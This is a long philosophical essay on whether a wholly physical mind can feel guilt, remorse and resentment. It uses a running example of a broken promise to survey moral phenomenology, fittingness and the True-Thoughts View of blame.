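# Whether a purely physical mind can feel guilt, remorse and a sense of being wronged

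## What guilt, remorse and resentment are, and why a physical mind raises a question

Guilt, remorse and resentment are emotions that people feel about wrongdoing. Guilt is a painful emotion about something one has done or failed to do, which usually seems wrong to the person feeling it. Remorse is guilt that centres on the victim and includes a wish to undo or repair the harm. Resentment is anger at someone for wronging oneself.

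These emotions raise a problem for physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical or wholly fixed by physical facts. A brain consists of cells that exchange chemical and electrical signals. Guilt seems to represent a different sort of fact, that a person ought not to have acted as she did. It is unclear how an arrangement of cells could represent such a fact, or whether a physical world contains any such facts.

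Most of this discussion uses one example. Ana promised to drive Ben to hospital but stayed at home to watch a match instead. That evening she felt guilty, and Ben felt that she had wronged him.

### What Ana and Ben feel

Meriste's *The Emotion of Guilt* (2025) gives the traditional definition of guilt as a painful feeling about having done something morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) argues that guilt needs both the painful feeling and the thought of having done wrong, because what is left without either one isn't guilt. If Ana felt no distress, she would only be coolly admitting that she broke her word, and her distress could just as well be worry about Ben's health if she didn't think she had done wrong.

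Ana's guilt becomes remorse when her thoughts move from the broken promise to Ben himself, waiting at his door with a bag, and she wants to make it up to him. Regret doesn't require her to be at fault. She could regret that Ben missed his appointment even if the hospital had cancelled it, and Ferguson, in *Feeling Responsible*, describes a kind of regret that people feel over harms done by others they have social ties to. Meriste sets out the usual contrast between guilt and shame, that guilt concerns a particular deed and shame concerns the self, so Ana feels ashamed if she takes the afternoon as proof that she is a selfish friend. People also feel ashamed of their looks, which aren't a moral matter.

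Not everyone accepts these distinctions. Brookes argues in *Shame vs. Guilt* that guilt is a kind of shame, because how people act reflects on the whole self. *Cousins of Regret* grants that people can often tell regret, remorse, shame and guilt apart but denies that the differences are deep. The dispute matters little here, because any emotion that presents an act as wrong will raise the problem, whatever it is called.

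Ben's side of the story draws mostly on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand, the pain may be just as sharp whether he did it by accident while trying to help me or out of contempt, but I would strongly resent him only if he did it out of contempt. On this account, resentment reflects a demand that other people show us some goodwill or regard. Indignation, which Ben's sister feels when she hears about the match, reflects the same demand on someone else's behalf. Guilt and remorse are related to these feelings, since they go with the demands people make on themselves for the sake of others.

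The account explains why some excuses work. Suppose Ben learns that Ana set out on time and a lorry hit her car. He has still missed his appointment, but nothing in her conduct showed disregard for him, so he no longer has grounds to resent her. Strawson separates such excuses from pleas like "he's only a child", which exempt the person from ordinary resentment altogether. If a four-year-old had promised Ben the lift, he would have been foolish to resent her for not turning up.

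Meriste collects cases of people who feel guilty although they do not think they did wrong, including drivers who killed someone through no fault of their own and survivors of disasters in which others died. One of the drivers, David Peters, caused a motorcyclist's death. Years later he told a priest about his guilt, and the priest replied that he had no need to confess because it was an accident. Defenders of the traditional definition have to conclude either that such people secretly judge themselves at fault or that they feel something other than guilt. Meriste finds both answers uncharitable and counts the cases as guilt. Her wider account still gives guilt a moral content, because she argues for a moralised view of the harm involved and traces survivor guilt to a sense of comparative injustice. It therefore does not make guilt easier for a physicalist to explain, since a brain state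 that represents a death as undeserved is no less puzzling than one that represents a broken promise as wrong.

### Three meanings of "normative state"

Philosophers often call guilt a normative state, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

Calling a state normative may mean only that it can be correct or incorrect by some standard. This report will call such a state a *norm-governed state*. Many norm-governed states have no connection to morality. If Ana believes that the match starts at three and it starts at four, her belief is incorrect. Emotions seem open to the same kind of assessment. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, points out that when a person fears something harmless, it is the fear that ought to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), an emotion is fitting when its object has the property that the emotion ascribes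 to it. Fear of a bear, for example, is fitting when the bear is dangerous.

A person can be guilty without feeling guilty, or feel guilty without being guilty. Meriste reports a test devised by the psychologist Andrew Ortony, which finds no difference between being sad and feeling sad but a large one between being guilty and feeling guilty. If Ana had carelessly forgotten her promise and felt nothing, she would still have been guilty. She might also wake up stricken about a promise she made only in a dream, though she had broken no real promise.

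A second meaning is that the state represents something as wrong, owed or deserved. This is *moral content*. Ana's guilt and Ben's resentment appear to have it, but Ana's belief about kick-off time does not. Tappolet describes a family of theories on which being angry at someone is the same thing as judging that the person has wronged or offended you. Other theorists replace the judgement with a perception or a bodily attitude.

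Finally, the phrase may mean that the state itself gives a person reasons to act. A toothache, for example, gives you a reason to see a dentist, though it represents no wrong. It is less obvious whether guilt gives reasons too. Ana certainly has a reason to apologise, but the broken promise seems to supply it, and she would have it even if she felt no guilt. Her guilt plainly motivates her to apologise. *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* describes the standard view, on which people who feel guilty are moved to apologise, compensate and otherwise make amends. But being motivated to do something is different from having a reason to do it. If a hypnotist gave Ana an urge to apologise to someone she had never wronged, the urge alone would not give her a reason to apologise.

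Many arguments about physical minds go wrong because they switch between these meanings. Explaining how a brain state can be mistaken about when a match starts is real progress, but it doesn't yet explain how a brain state can represent an act as wrong. A theory that explained both might still not explain why anyone should care that an act is wrong.

### What it is for a physical state to be guilt

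Many physicalists define mental states such as guilt by the job they do. They do not usually claim that guilt is one particular pattern of firing cells, the same in everyone. Similarly, something is an alarm clock if a person can set it for a certain time and it makes a noise when that time comes. A wind-up clock does this with springs and gears, and a phone does it with a chip and a speaker. The job is the *functional role*, and each mechanism *realises* it. Neither mechanism needs a non-physical part to do the job.

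Guilt typically arises when a person thinks she has done wrong. It hurts, holds her attention on the deed and inclines her to make amends. On a functional view, whatever plays this role in her brain realises her guilt, and something built quite differently might play the same role in another creature. *The Five Marks of the Mental* (Pernu, 2017) cites an early version of this idea from the Confucian Fan Chên, who held some fifteen hundred years ago that the body is the soul's material basis and the soul is the functioning of the body.

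If Ana sets the clock for six and it rings at five, it has gone wrong, even though every gear obeyed the laws of mechanics, because her setting is the standard for when it should ring. Nobody set Ana's brain to produce guilt on the right occasions, so a physicalist has to find another source for the standard. Natural selection and learning are the usual candidates.

The word "physical" is also hard to define. Pernu recalls a dilemma from the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what present-day physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because that physics is incomplete. If it means what some finished physics will describe, nobody knows what physicalism means. The debate about guilt needs only a rougher sense, in which "physical" covers bodies, brains and surroundings, as the natural sciences investigate them, and whatever those things fully determine.

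Having an emotion may also differ from consciously feeling it. Ben can resent Ana for a month, even while he is sound asleep. Some philosophers treat such long-standing resentment as only a disposition to have the emotion, but Díaz, in *Against emotions as feelings*, sees no good reason to deny that it is an emotion itself. He also argues that short episodes can go unfelt. In his example, a friend makes a hurtful remark and apologises, and the conversation resumes pleasantly, except that you now attack the friend's every claim. When asked whether you are still hurt, you look for a bad feeling and find none, but after reviewing what you said, you concede that you were probably angry.

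The experimental support for this is limited. Díaz relies on a study by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues in which 39 undergraduates saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a beverage than those who saw angry faces, but the groups did not differ in how they said they felt. That is some evidence that people can have a good or bad reaction they cannot report. But such a reaction is very different from guilt, and a sceptic can reply that the feelings were present but too faint to mention. Other philosophers argue against the whole idea, as *The case against unconscious emotions* (2007) does.

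Solving the famous problem of why any brain state feels like something would not explain how Ana's guilt can be correct. Pernu also sets the felt side of experience apart from the other features that make minds seem non-physical, because people do not seem to rely on norms when they ascribe it.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The problem about guilt comes down to a conflict among four claims, each of which has some appeal.

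1. The mind is wholly physical.
2. Guilt represents an act as wrong, and it is sometimes correct.
3. Wrongness and correctness are not physical.
4. A wholly physical state can neither represent nor answer to anything that is not physical.

A state "answers to" something if it is correct or incorrect depending on what that thing is like. Suppose that Ana's guilt is correct. If her mind is wholly physical, her guilt is a physical state. That state represents her staying at home as wrong, and wrongness is not physical. So a physical state correctly represents something non-physical, which claim 4 rules out. Rejecting any one of the four claims leaves the other three consistent.

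Claim 2 is close to common sense, since Ana did let Ben down. Claim 3 rests on the thought that even a full description of what happened leaves open what ought to have happened. Ana's promise is an example. Turp (2011), in *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, notes that the standards governing promising distinguish a promise from a mere collection of sounds and gestures. Claim 3 is compatible with wrongness depending on physical facts, but not with its consisting in them. Claim 4 draws on the worry that wrongness, if it is not physical, could not affect a brain. It is also the easiest claim to doubt at first sight, because people think about many things that do not affect them, including things that do not exist.

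The main positions in the debate differ in what they give up.

| Position | What it rejects or reinterprets |
|---|---|
| Dualist | Denies that the mind is wholly physical. |
| Reductionist | Denies that wrongness and correctness are non-physical, and says which physical, functional or historical facts they consist in. |
| Non-naturalist | Holds that wrongness is real and non-physical, and so, if a physicalist about the mind, denies that physical states cannot represent or answer to it. |
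| Error theorist | Denies that guilt is ever correct, because no act has the wrongness that guilt ascribes to it. |
| Expressivist | Reinterprets claim 2: to call an act wrong, or guilt over it correct, is chiefly to express an attitude or commitment. |
| Eliminativist | Denies that guilt represents anything as wrong, because no state has such content. |

An error theorist who is also a physicalist must relax claim 4 as well, because they still believe in brain states that represent wrongness, a non-physical property that nothing has. The dualist escapes the contradiction but explains little more. Pernu points out that the gap between how things are and how they ought to be is not specific to matter. If Ana has an immaterial soul, the state of that soul is one more fact about how things are, so it is just as hard to explain what makes her guilt correct.

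Studies of brain damage, stimulation and imaging are evidence about whether the mind is wholly physical and what realises guilt in humans, but no scan of Ana could reveal whether she was wrong to stay at home. People's descriptions of their own guilt are evidence about whether guilt represents an act as wrong. They are weaker evidence that guilt is ever correct, since a person can describe her experience accurately and be mistaken about morality. Research on children and other animals can show how much of guilt's role develops before, or without, any thought of a wrong. Experiments on people's beliefs about causation test whether they think someone whose act had physical causes can still deserve blame. The results support a view about when guilt is correct only so far as those beliefs are reliable. Artificial agents are wholly physical, so they test how much of guilt's role a physical system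 can fill. The evidence on whether wrongness is non-physical, and whether any physical state could represent it if so, is mostly argument, together with the success or failure of attempts to say in physical terms what wrongness and moral content are.

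## First-person descriptions of moral feeling

Much of the evidence that guilt represents an act as wrong comes from people examining and describing their own moral experience. Philosophers call this work *moral phenomenology*. Its practitioners agree on some broad features of moral experience but disagree about what causes them and whether people experience moral facts at all.

### A demand from outside

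The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum gave one of the most detailed descriptions of moral feeling in *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). He held that when a person sees that she ought to do something, she feels a demand to do it that seems to come from her situation and not from her wishes. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, quotes his description of such demands as "emanating from 'outside' us".

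Suppose the match is about to start and Ana has not yet decided to stay at home. Ben is waiting, she said she would come, and she feels that she has to go. Wanting to see the match does not make the feeling disappear. Hunger is different, because if she lost her appetite, nothing would press her to make lunch. Mandelbaum thought that the demand rests on a sense of what fits the situation. Driving to Ben's house fits a situation in which she promised to, and settling down on the sofa does not. (This is a relation between an act and a situation, not between an emotion and its object.)

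Her guilt that evening is a slightly different experience, because by then it is too late to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandelbaum distinguished the "direct" judgements of someone facing a choice from "removed" judgements about other people or one's own past. Guilt and resentment accompany removed judgements. He thought both kinds of judgement rest on a grasp of what is fitting, but only direct ones involve the felt demand. The idea of a felt demand therefore describes Ana's afternoon better than her evening, unless her guilt brings a new demand, such as to ring Ben and apologise.

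Mandelbaum took his description to favour moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A predecessor drew a more ambitious conclusion, taking similar feelings as evidence of God.

### Newman and the unseen judge

In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), the theologian John Henry Newman observed that people who go against their conscience feel responsible, ashamed and frightened. Revision World's *Conscience* quotes his conclusion that "there is One to whom we are responsible, before whom we are ashamed".

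Newman's argument depends on the fact that people usually have feelings such as guilt and shame towards a person. Ana could be ashamed in front of a neighbour but not in front of a wardrobe. Yet she could feel the same if nobody knew what she had done. Even if Ben believed that she had been ill, she might still feel that she had to answer to someone. Newman concluded that this someone is God.

His description is more persuasive than his conclusion. A naturalist, who explains conscience by the same kinds of causes as the rest of nature, can accept that guilt feels like answering to a person but explain that feeling differently. The philosopher Jean Hampton sketched such an explanation, which she called "psycho-social", although she did not think it captured how moral authority feels. Horgan and Timmons (2018), in *Gripped by authority*, quote her example of a rule in dressage that riders must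 braid their horses' manes. On this account, riders feel bound by the rule because of the social forces that produced it and their psychological responses to those forces. Similarly, Ana learned right and wrong from people who watched her and cared what she did, and she may still feel watched when they are gone.

If Ana's upbringing is enough to explain the feeling, the feeling is little evidence for an unseen judge. This does not prove that there is no judge, since Ana also learned arithmetic from other people, and that is no reason to doubt arithmetic. *Newman and the four aspects of conscience* defends a more modest version of Newman's point, as a challenge to anyone who denies having a faculty that points towards an authority outside us. A naturalist could admit to having the faculty and still doubt that the authority exists.

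Ben is a more obvious person for Ana to feel answerable to. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that obligation begins in meeting another person, whose face we experience as a summons. Bertocci (1970), in *The Person, Obligation, and Value*, described obligation as an imperative to do the best one can, which a person feels when choosing among alternatives. He rejected accounts of it as the voice of God or of society. These writers all describe something like a command, but they disagree about who, if anyone, issues it. Even if Newman were right about God, the mind that feels judged might still be physical.

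### Taking guilt apart

Most of these descriptions rely on introspection, attending to one's own experience and reporting what one finds. Ana can tell by introspection that her feeling is unpleasant and that it concerns the promise. Philosophers who use this method generalise from such reports.

Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical movement called phenomenology, wanted to know what any experience of a given kind must contain. He first set aside the question of whether the things a person experiences really exist, to study them as she experiences them. He then used *imaginative variation*, imagining an experience without each of its features in turn. If the experience would still be of the same kind without a feature, that feature is not essential.

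Suppose Ana is sitting in her kitchen with a tight stomach, picturing Ben at his door. She could still feel guilty without picturing Ben, and probably without the tight stomach. She would stop feeling guilty only if she lost the distress or the thought that she had done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this reasoning to conclude that guilt needs both.

The case that guilt requires the thought of having done wrong is weaker than the case that it requires distress. If Meriste is right about the blameless drivers, a person can feel guilty without believing that he did wrong. Someone who still thinks the thought is required could reply that it must at least *seem* to such a driver that he did wrong, as a straight stick in water looks bent even to a person who knows better. Husserl believed that imaginative variation reveals necessary truths about experiences and not just the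 limits of our imaginations. But if two people imagine the same driver and disagree about whether he feels guilt, the method gives them no further way to decide, and they may only be using the word "guilt" differently.

Phenomenologists also disagree about whether emotions reveal wrongs or respond to them. Some hold that being outraged when someone mistreats a child is a way of seeing the treatment as brutal. Dietrich von Hildebrand thought instead that we first feel the brutality of the treatment and then respond to it with outrage. So guilt may be how Ana becomes aware of her wrong, or it may be her reaction to already being aware of it. A physicalist faces much the same problem either way, because both accounts say that she is aware of a wrong.

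### Arguments from a contrast

Introspection can be too blunt to show exactly what an experience represents. The philosopher Susanna Siegel asked whether people see only colours, shapes and the like or can also see that something is, say, a pine tree. Staring harder at a tree will not answer this. She used a *phenomenal contrast argument*, which has four steps:

1. Choose two experiences that differ in as few relevant ways as possible. For example, a person looks at a forest before and after she learns to recognise pines.
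2. Establish by introspection that the two experiences feel different. After she has learned, the pines look familiar.
3. List the possible explanations of the difference.
4. Argue that the best explanation is that the later experience represents the trees as pines.

Introspection only has to detect a difference, which is much easier than identifying what the difference is. The rest of the argument depends on how good the rival explanations are.

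Preston Werner applied the argument to morality in 2016, using Gilbert Harman's example of turning a corner and seeing youths pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. Werner imagined two people who see this. Norma responds with ordinary empathy, but Pathos cannot feel empathy, so their experiences differ. Werner argued that the best explanation of this difference is that Norma's visual experience represents the act as wrong.

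Pekka Väyrynen objected in 2018 that wrongness might belong to Norma's experience as a whole without being something she sees. He also offered a simpler explanation, that her training and background beliefs lead her spontaneously from what she sees to the judgement that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as far from settled.

A contrast argument about guilt would face a similar difficulty. Someone just like Ana might know that she wrongly broke her promise but feel nothing. Her experience would differ from Ana's, but both women would represent the act as wrong, so the difference may be only that Ana feels pain. The contrast would not show that the feeling adds moral content to the thought.

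McGrath criticises an argument of this type by James Hutton. Hutton describes Fred, who thinks slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness. Fred watches the television series *Roots*, is deeply moved and changes his mind. Barney, who cannot feel emotion, also watches it but does not change his mind. Hutton concludes that moral experiences are emotions. McGrath accepts that emotion may explain why Fred changed his mind, but she denies that the conclusion follows. A reader of *The Scarlet Letter* can learn that Hester wears a scarlet letter without seeing anything red, but it would be absurd to infer that experiences of colour are not visual.

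In *Moral Experience*, Kriegel describes a safer use for contrasts: helping people notice a feeling that is hard to put into words. He suggests comparing indignation with anger, frustration and sorrow to grasp what it is like. Ben could do the same for resentment by comparing how he feels about the match with how he would have felt if a lorry had hit Ana's car. The comparison would help him identify the feeling, but it would not prove anything about moral facts.

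### Whether guilt presents wrongness as part of the world

Mandelbaum held that moral demands seem to come from outside us. Horgan and Timmons say that even if he was right, it does not follow that people experience wrongness as a feature of the world, the way they experience the colour of a car.

Horgan and Timmons discuss Clive Linley, a composer in Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. While walking and working on a melody, Clive sees a man attack a woman. He realises that he must help her but hurries away to save the melody. Afterwards he tells himself that he is feeling excitement, not shame. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the feeling is shame.

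They list several elements in what Clive feels when he realises that he must help the woman. Her danger pulls him towards helping, and he cannot escape the pull. It seems to come from outside him and to be independent of his desires, since he would much rather keep composing. Helping seems compellingly right, and he is somewhat motivated to do it.

Horgan and Timmons point out that Clive's ordinary belief that the woman is in danger has most of the same elements as his judgement that he ought to help. Her screams pull him towards that belief from outside, and he cannot help forming it, though he would prefer not to. So the sense of an outside pull may come from her danger, without a further fact that he ought to help. Their theory is a form of expressivism, though they also count moral judgements as beliefs of a special kind. An ordinary belief commits a person to the world being a certain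 way, whereas a moral judgement is a different kind of commitment, here to Clive's helping, and does not describe a moral fact.

A realist could use the same comparison to argue that Clive's belief about the danger represents a fact, so if his moral judgement feels similar, perhaps it represents one too. Horgan and Timmons do not rule this out. Their *neutrality thesis* is only that we cannot tell by introspection whether moral experience represents moral facts.

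They also compare moral guilt with the guilt of breaking a diet. A dieter who lapses may feel guilty, but the diet had authority over her only because she wanted to lose weight and chose to follow it. Moral guilt seems to involve an authority that does not depend on what a person wants or chooses. For example, Ana's promise would still have bound her if she had lost interest in Ben.

FitzPatrick (2021), in *Moral Phenomenology and the Value-Laden World*, argues that Horgan and Timmons have not accounted for this authority. He compares two cases. In one, a driver knocks a child off her bicycle and speeds away, and you feel you must help her. In the other, a café you have chosen to support cannot pay its rent, and you feel you must donate. In both cases you are thinking about someone else's need, not your own desires. But you know that your commitment to the café was optional. In the child's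 case, the moral standard itself seems to deserve your commitment, and anyone who did not share that commitment would seem to be making a mistake.

Expressivists explain people's basic moral standards by their psychology and upbringing. FitzPatrick concludes that expressivists must treat this part of moral experience as misleading, which is what Horgan and Timmons wanted to avoid.

An expressivist might answer that failing to notice where a standard came from is different from feeling that it came from nowhere in particular. Ana does not usually notice where she got her accent, but she is not mistaken about its origin. FitzPatrick therefore needs his stronger description, that people feel the standard deserves everyone's commitment. Many people would agree that everyone ought to help the child, but it is less clear whether this is part of the feeling or an opinion that accompanies it.

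FitzPatrick accepts that his argument so far is compatible with a Kantian view, on which moral standards come from a person's own rational will. His case for realism in particular relies on guilt and remorse. During a quarrel with a relative, you might shout something hurtful that they once confided to you and tear up a drawing they made for you, then see how badly you have hurt them. On one Kantian account, you did wrong by acting inconsistently with commitments that everyone takes on simply by acting. FitzPatrick thinks this is far from what the remorse feels like. In his view, you feel that you have violated something precious in the other person, somewhat as you might if you had ruined a work of art.

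This description of remorse is convincing, and it counts against the view that the wrong has its source in the wrongdoer's own will. It counts less against Horgan and Timmons, who can say that the remorse responds to the relative's pain, which is also outside you. They would deny that the relative's value is a further fact that you encounter, and it is hard to think of anything in the feeling that would prove them wrong.

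FitzPatrick could also win this argument without showing that guilt is ever correct. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed that moral thought seems to be about objective moral features of the world but denied that such features exist. FitzPatrick treats appearances as a starting point that other arguments could overturn.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Kriegel asks whether moral experiences have a "phenomenal signature", a felt quality that all of them share and nothing else has. Philosophers disagree about which experiences count as moral. McGrath notes that Mandelbaum meant felt demands, while Robert Audi starts with emotions, such as indignation at a lazy student who copies from a hard-working one, and Garrett Cullity seems to mean moral judgements themselves.

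Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued against the view that moral experiences share a common character. Joshua Glasgow defends something close to Mandelbaum's view in *Does Direct Moral Judgment Have a Phenomenal Essence?* (2013), proposing that people always feel a categorical demand when they directly judge an act obligatory or forbidden. He argues that people who do not notice this demand may not be attending to it. That may be so, but it makes the proposal hard to test, since reports of feeling no such demand no longer count against it. The proposal also leaves out judgements about the past, which are the ones that go with guilt. Kriegel points out that moral phenomenology does not need a common signature. Ana's guilt may represent her act as wrong even if it shares no feeling with respect or gratitude.

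A more serious problem is that people's theories may influence what they report. Suppose a colleague once saved your job, and years later a supervisor asks you whether this colleague is suited to their current job. You truthfully say no. W. D. Ross held that gratitude is one of several basic duties, and some philosophers defend his view by saying that you would feel some remorse for not fulfilling that duty. Mandelbaum imagined himself in the same position and reported regret about the situation but no remorse. Each report fits the theory of the person giving it. People can also have personal motives for misdescribing a feeling, as Clive does when he calls his shame excitement.

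Even a perfectly accurate report would not reveal what guilt is made of. Kriegel distinguishes the question of what an experience is from the question of how it came about. Ana could describe her guilt in detail without knowing that she has neurons, and she could not tell from her description whether a brain or a soul was responsible. A neuroscientist looking for its causes would still need such a description to know whether she was studying guilt or fear. Any physical theory of guilt will have to explain why it hurts, why the act seems wrong and why the demand does not seem optional.

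A person can feel guilty whether or not the act really was wrong. McGrath observes that experiences of colour would still be experiences of colour if they systematically misled us about the colours of things, and she says the same of moral experience. If Ana woke up feeling guilty about a promise she had made only in a dream, her guilt might feel exactly as it did on the evening after the match.

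## Whether guilt and resentment can be true or false

Unlike a headache, guilt can be mistaken, as when Ana feels guilty about a promise she made only in a dream. Most philosophers of emotion agree that such guilt fails to meet a standard, but they disagree about where the standard comes from and whether an emotion that meets it is true in the way a belief can be. Their answers bear on claim 2, that guilt represents an act as wrong and is sometimes correct.

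### Three theories and a sandwich

An emotion is recalcitrant if it persists even though the person judges it to be unwarranted. Such emotions are a good test of any theory of what emotions represent. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes a man raised in an Orthodox Jewish household, where he learned not to eat pork or mix meat with dairy. He now rejects these rules and sees nothing wrong with breaking them, but he still feels guilty whenever he orders a Cuban sandwich, which contains pork and cheese.

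According to the judgement theory, feeling guilty is at least partly a matter of judging that one has done wrong. The man would then judge both that eating the sandwich is wrong and that it isn't. People who contradict themselves usually don't notice, and they waver once someone points it out. But if you asked this man whether he ought to have ordered something else, he would say no at once and go on feeling guilty. A defender of the theory could say that he unconsciously judges that he did wrong, but his guilt would be the only evidence for that judgement.

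On the perceptual theory, guilt is like seeing. Eating pork could seem wrong to the man even though he knows it isn't, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent. This explains his case well, but nobody asks you to justify seeing the stick as bent, while "why do you feel guilty about that?" is a reasonable question, and having no answer is a little embarrassing.

*Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions* (Deonna and Teroni 2022) defends a third theory, attitudinalism, and starts with belief. If you believe that there are beers in the fridge, your belief is about beers and a fridge, not about truth, but it is correct only if it is true. Adding truth to what you represent would not explain this, since you can imagine that it is true that there are beers in the fridge without believing it. Truth is the standard because of what believing involves, such as relying on the claim when you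 decide what to do and responding to evidence for or against it.

Deonna and Teroni treat emotions similarly. A frightened person represents a dog and some of its features, such as its teeth and speed. Her fear is a way of reacting to the dog that is correct only if the dog is a threat. The fear itself does not have to include a representation of the dog as threatening. If we extend the theory to guilt, Ana represents that she stayed at home and that Ben missed his appointment, and her guilt is a way of reacting to this that is correct only if she did wrong.

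The man with the sandwich would then be reacting to his lunch in a way that is correct only if eating it is wrong. His beliefs don't contradict each other, but we can still criticise his reaction, unlike an illusion. However, Deonna and Teroni accept that, on their theory, emotions are reactions to values the person has already represented in some other way. This man does not judge that pork is forbidden, so it must merely strike him as forbidden, which is close to what the perceptual theorist proposed.

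Recalcitrant guilt is therefore evidence against the judgement theory, but it does not decide between the other two. A physicalist has to answer claim 4 whichever of those two is right. On the attitudinal theory, Ana's guilt need not represent wrongness, but whether it is correct still depends on whether she did wrong, and claim 4 denies that a physical state can represent wrongness or be correct or incorrect in this way. An earlier state must also register the wrong, and a physicalist has to explain how a physical state could do that.

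### The thoughts in blame

One simple proposal is that guilt, if it has content, is fitting exactly when that content is true. Clarke and Rawling's *True Blame* examines versions of this view held by Peter Graham, Gideon Rosen, Jada Strabbing and Douglas Portmore. All four hold that blaming emotions, chiefly resentment, indignation and guilt, include thoughts, and that such an emotion is fitting if and only if its thoughts are true. Strabbing calls this the True-Thoughts View. These thoughts need not be beliefs, so the view allows for recalcitrant guilt.

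They combine this with the claim that a person is blameworthy for an act if and only if some blaming emotion towards her would be fitting, whether or not anyone feels it. Ana would be blameworthy even if Ben never found out about the match and she never gave it another thought.

The four differ over which thoughts blame contains.

| Philosopher | Thoughts in blaming someone for an act |
|---|---|
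| Graham | She violated a moral requirement of respect. |
| Strabbing | She showed me too little good will, and she could have done better. (These are among the thoughts in resentment.) |
| Rosen | She did it. It was wrong. In doing it she showed an objectionable pattern of concern. She deserves to suffer for it. |
| Portmore | She did it. She violated a legitimate demand. She has not yet suffered all the guilt, regret and remorse that she deserves. |

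To find these thoughts, Strabbing asks what news would make the emotion go away. *In opposition to alethic views of moral responsibility* (Pál-Wallin, 2025) quotes Strabbing's example of Fred, who promised to collect you from the airport but doesn't appear. You resent him until a friend rings to say that Fred has just lost his job and is distraught. He still broke his promise, but you no longer think he did it because he didn't care about you. Strabbing infers that your resentment included the thought that he showed you too little good will.

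Rosen's list is the most detailed, and Ana's case shows how much each item asks for.

1. *Ana broke her promise to drive Ben.* This is true, and no more mysterious than any other fact about that afternoon.
2. *It was wrong of her to break it.* Ben needed the lift, and she had no better reason to stay than a football match, so nearly everyone would agree. But a physicalist who accepts it has to give up claim 3 or claim 4.
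3. *In breaking it, she showed an objectionable pattern of concern.* She cared more about the match than about getting Ben to hospital, which is a fact about her psychology. That it was objectionable to care in this way is a further claim. If she had stayed at home because her father had just died, this item would be false, even if she ought still to have phoned.
4. *She deserves to suffer for it.* This is the most doubtful item. Someone might agree that Ana behaved badly and see no sense in which she ought to suffer.

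If nobody ever deserves to suffer, then on Rosen's list no guilt has ever been fitting, however terrible the act. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to prefer a shorter list, such as Graham's. On Portmore's list, the more Ana suffers guilt for what she did, the less further suffering she deserves. Once she had suffered enough, she would deserve no more, and Ben's resentment would become false even though nothing about that afternoon had changed. That may be right, since people sometimes stop being angry with someone who plainly feels terrible, but it makes the truth of resentment depend on much more than the original wrong.

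### True thoughts and the wrong amount of feeling

Resentment can be too strong even when everything in it is accurate. If Ben were still shaking with rage at Ana thirty years later, his friends might tell him that it was only a lift. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call this a failure of *size*. They distinguish it from a failure of *shape*, in which the object lacks the feature that the emotion presents it as having, as when someone fears a harmless spider. Clarke and Rawling argue that the True-Thoughts View cannot explain failures of size.

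They borrow their main case from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch. Megan, aged ten, is playing in her front yard when her ball rolls into the flowerbed of her neighbour, Mr Anderson. It does no damage, but he rushes over and berates her until she leaves in tears. She resents him strongly, as she should. He never apologises. At forty, Megan has a family of her own and blames him only very slightly. She still thinks that his outburst was just as serious, that he was just as able to control himself, and that he deserves to feel just as guilty. But she feels less resentment and has less urge to do anything about it.

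Philosophers disagree about whether Megan's resentment should have faded. Some think that strong resentment is still fitting and that she is now underreacting, though reasonably. Coleman and Sarch think it would no longer be fitting, because she has grown up, moved away and taken on other concerns. Oded Na'aman holds that some emotions use up their own justification the longer they last, as a fire uses up its fuel. Clarke and Rawling's argument doesn't depend on which view is right. They argue that Megan could have reached forty with the same thoughts whether her resentment was faint or undiminished. If those thoughts are true, both reactions count as fitting on the True-Thoughts View. But if the strength of resentment affects whether it is fitting, at most one of them should count as fitting.

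Megan's case works better than some of Clarke and Rawling's others, because it is hard to deny that she blames Anderson less than she once did. They also compare your anger at a friend who deceived you with your blame of a foreign prince who had a journalist murdered years ago. You might feel much angrier at the friend without thinking that the friend did anything worse. But Clarke and Rawling concede that you may still blame the prince more severely, so being angrier at the friend does not clearly mean blaming the friend more.

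Defenders of the True-Thoughts View have tried to explain differences in the strength of resentment by differences in the thoughts it contains. Portmore proposes that the intensity of blame depends on how much guilt, regret and remorse it represents the person as deserving. Megan's resentment could then stay as strong only if she thought Anderson still deserved as much, and could fade only if she came to think he deserved less. Clarke and Rawling reply that this is not what happens. Rosen suggests that resentment contains a desire for some particular payback, together with the thought that the person deserves it. But Megan's desire for the same payback can weaken without adding a new thought.

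Another option is to add a thought about how much the offence matters in one's own life, since Anderson's outburst surely matters less to Megan at forty. If this means how much it matters *to her*, then the blame of a person who broods over trivial slights would always be fitting, because they do matter to him. If it means how much the offence objectively matters in one's life, people are rarely in a position to know, and it often seems irrelevant, since severe blame of Pol Pot is fitting even for someone whose life his crimes never touched. One could also add the thought that *this emotion, at this strength, is fitting*. That would always give the right answer, but only by using the idea of fittingness that the view was supposed to explain.

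In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason raises a similar objection with a case about guilt. Beatrice has committed a grave offence, and her guilt accurately represents it as grave, but she has only a weak motivation to make amends. Her guilt therefore seems inadequate, even though it is accurate. Someone could reply that her guilt is just the accurate representation, and that the weak motivation is a separate effect of it. Mason answers that when we tell people that something wasn't *that* embarrassing, we are criticising how much they dwell on it and what their embarrassment drives them to do, so attention and motivation are part of the emotion.

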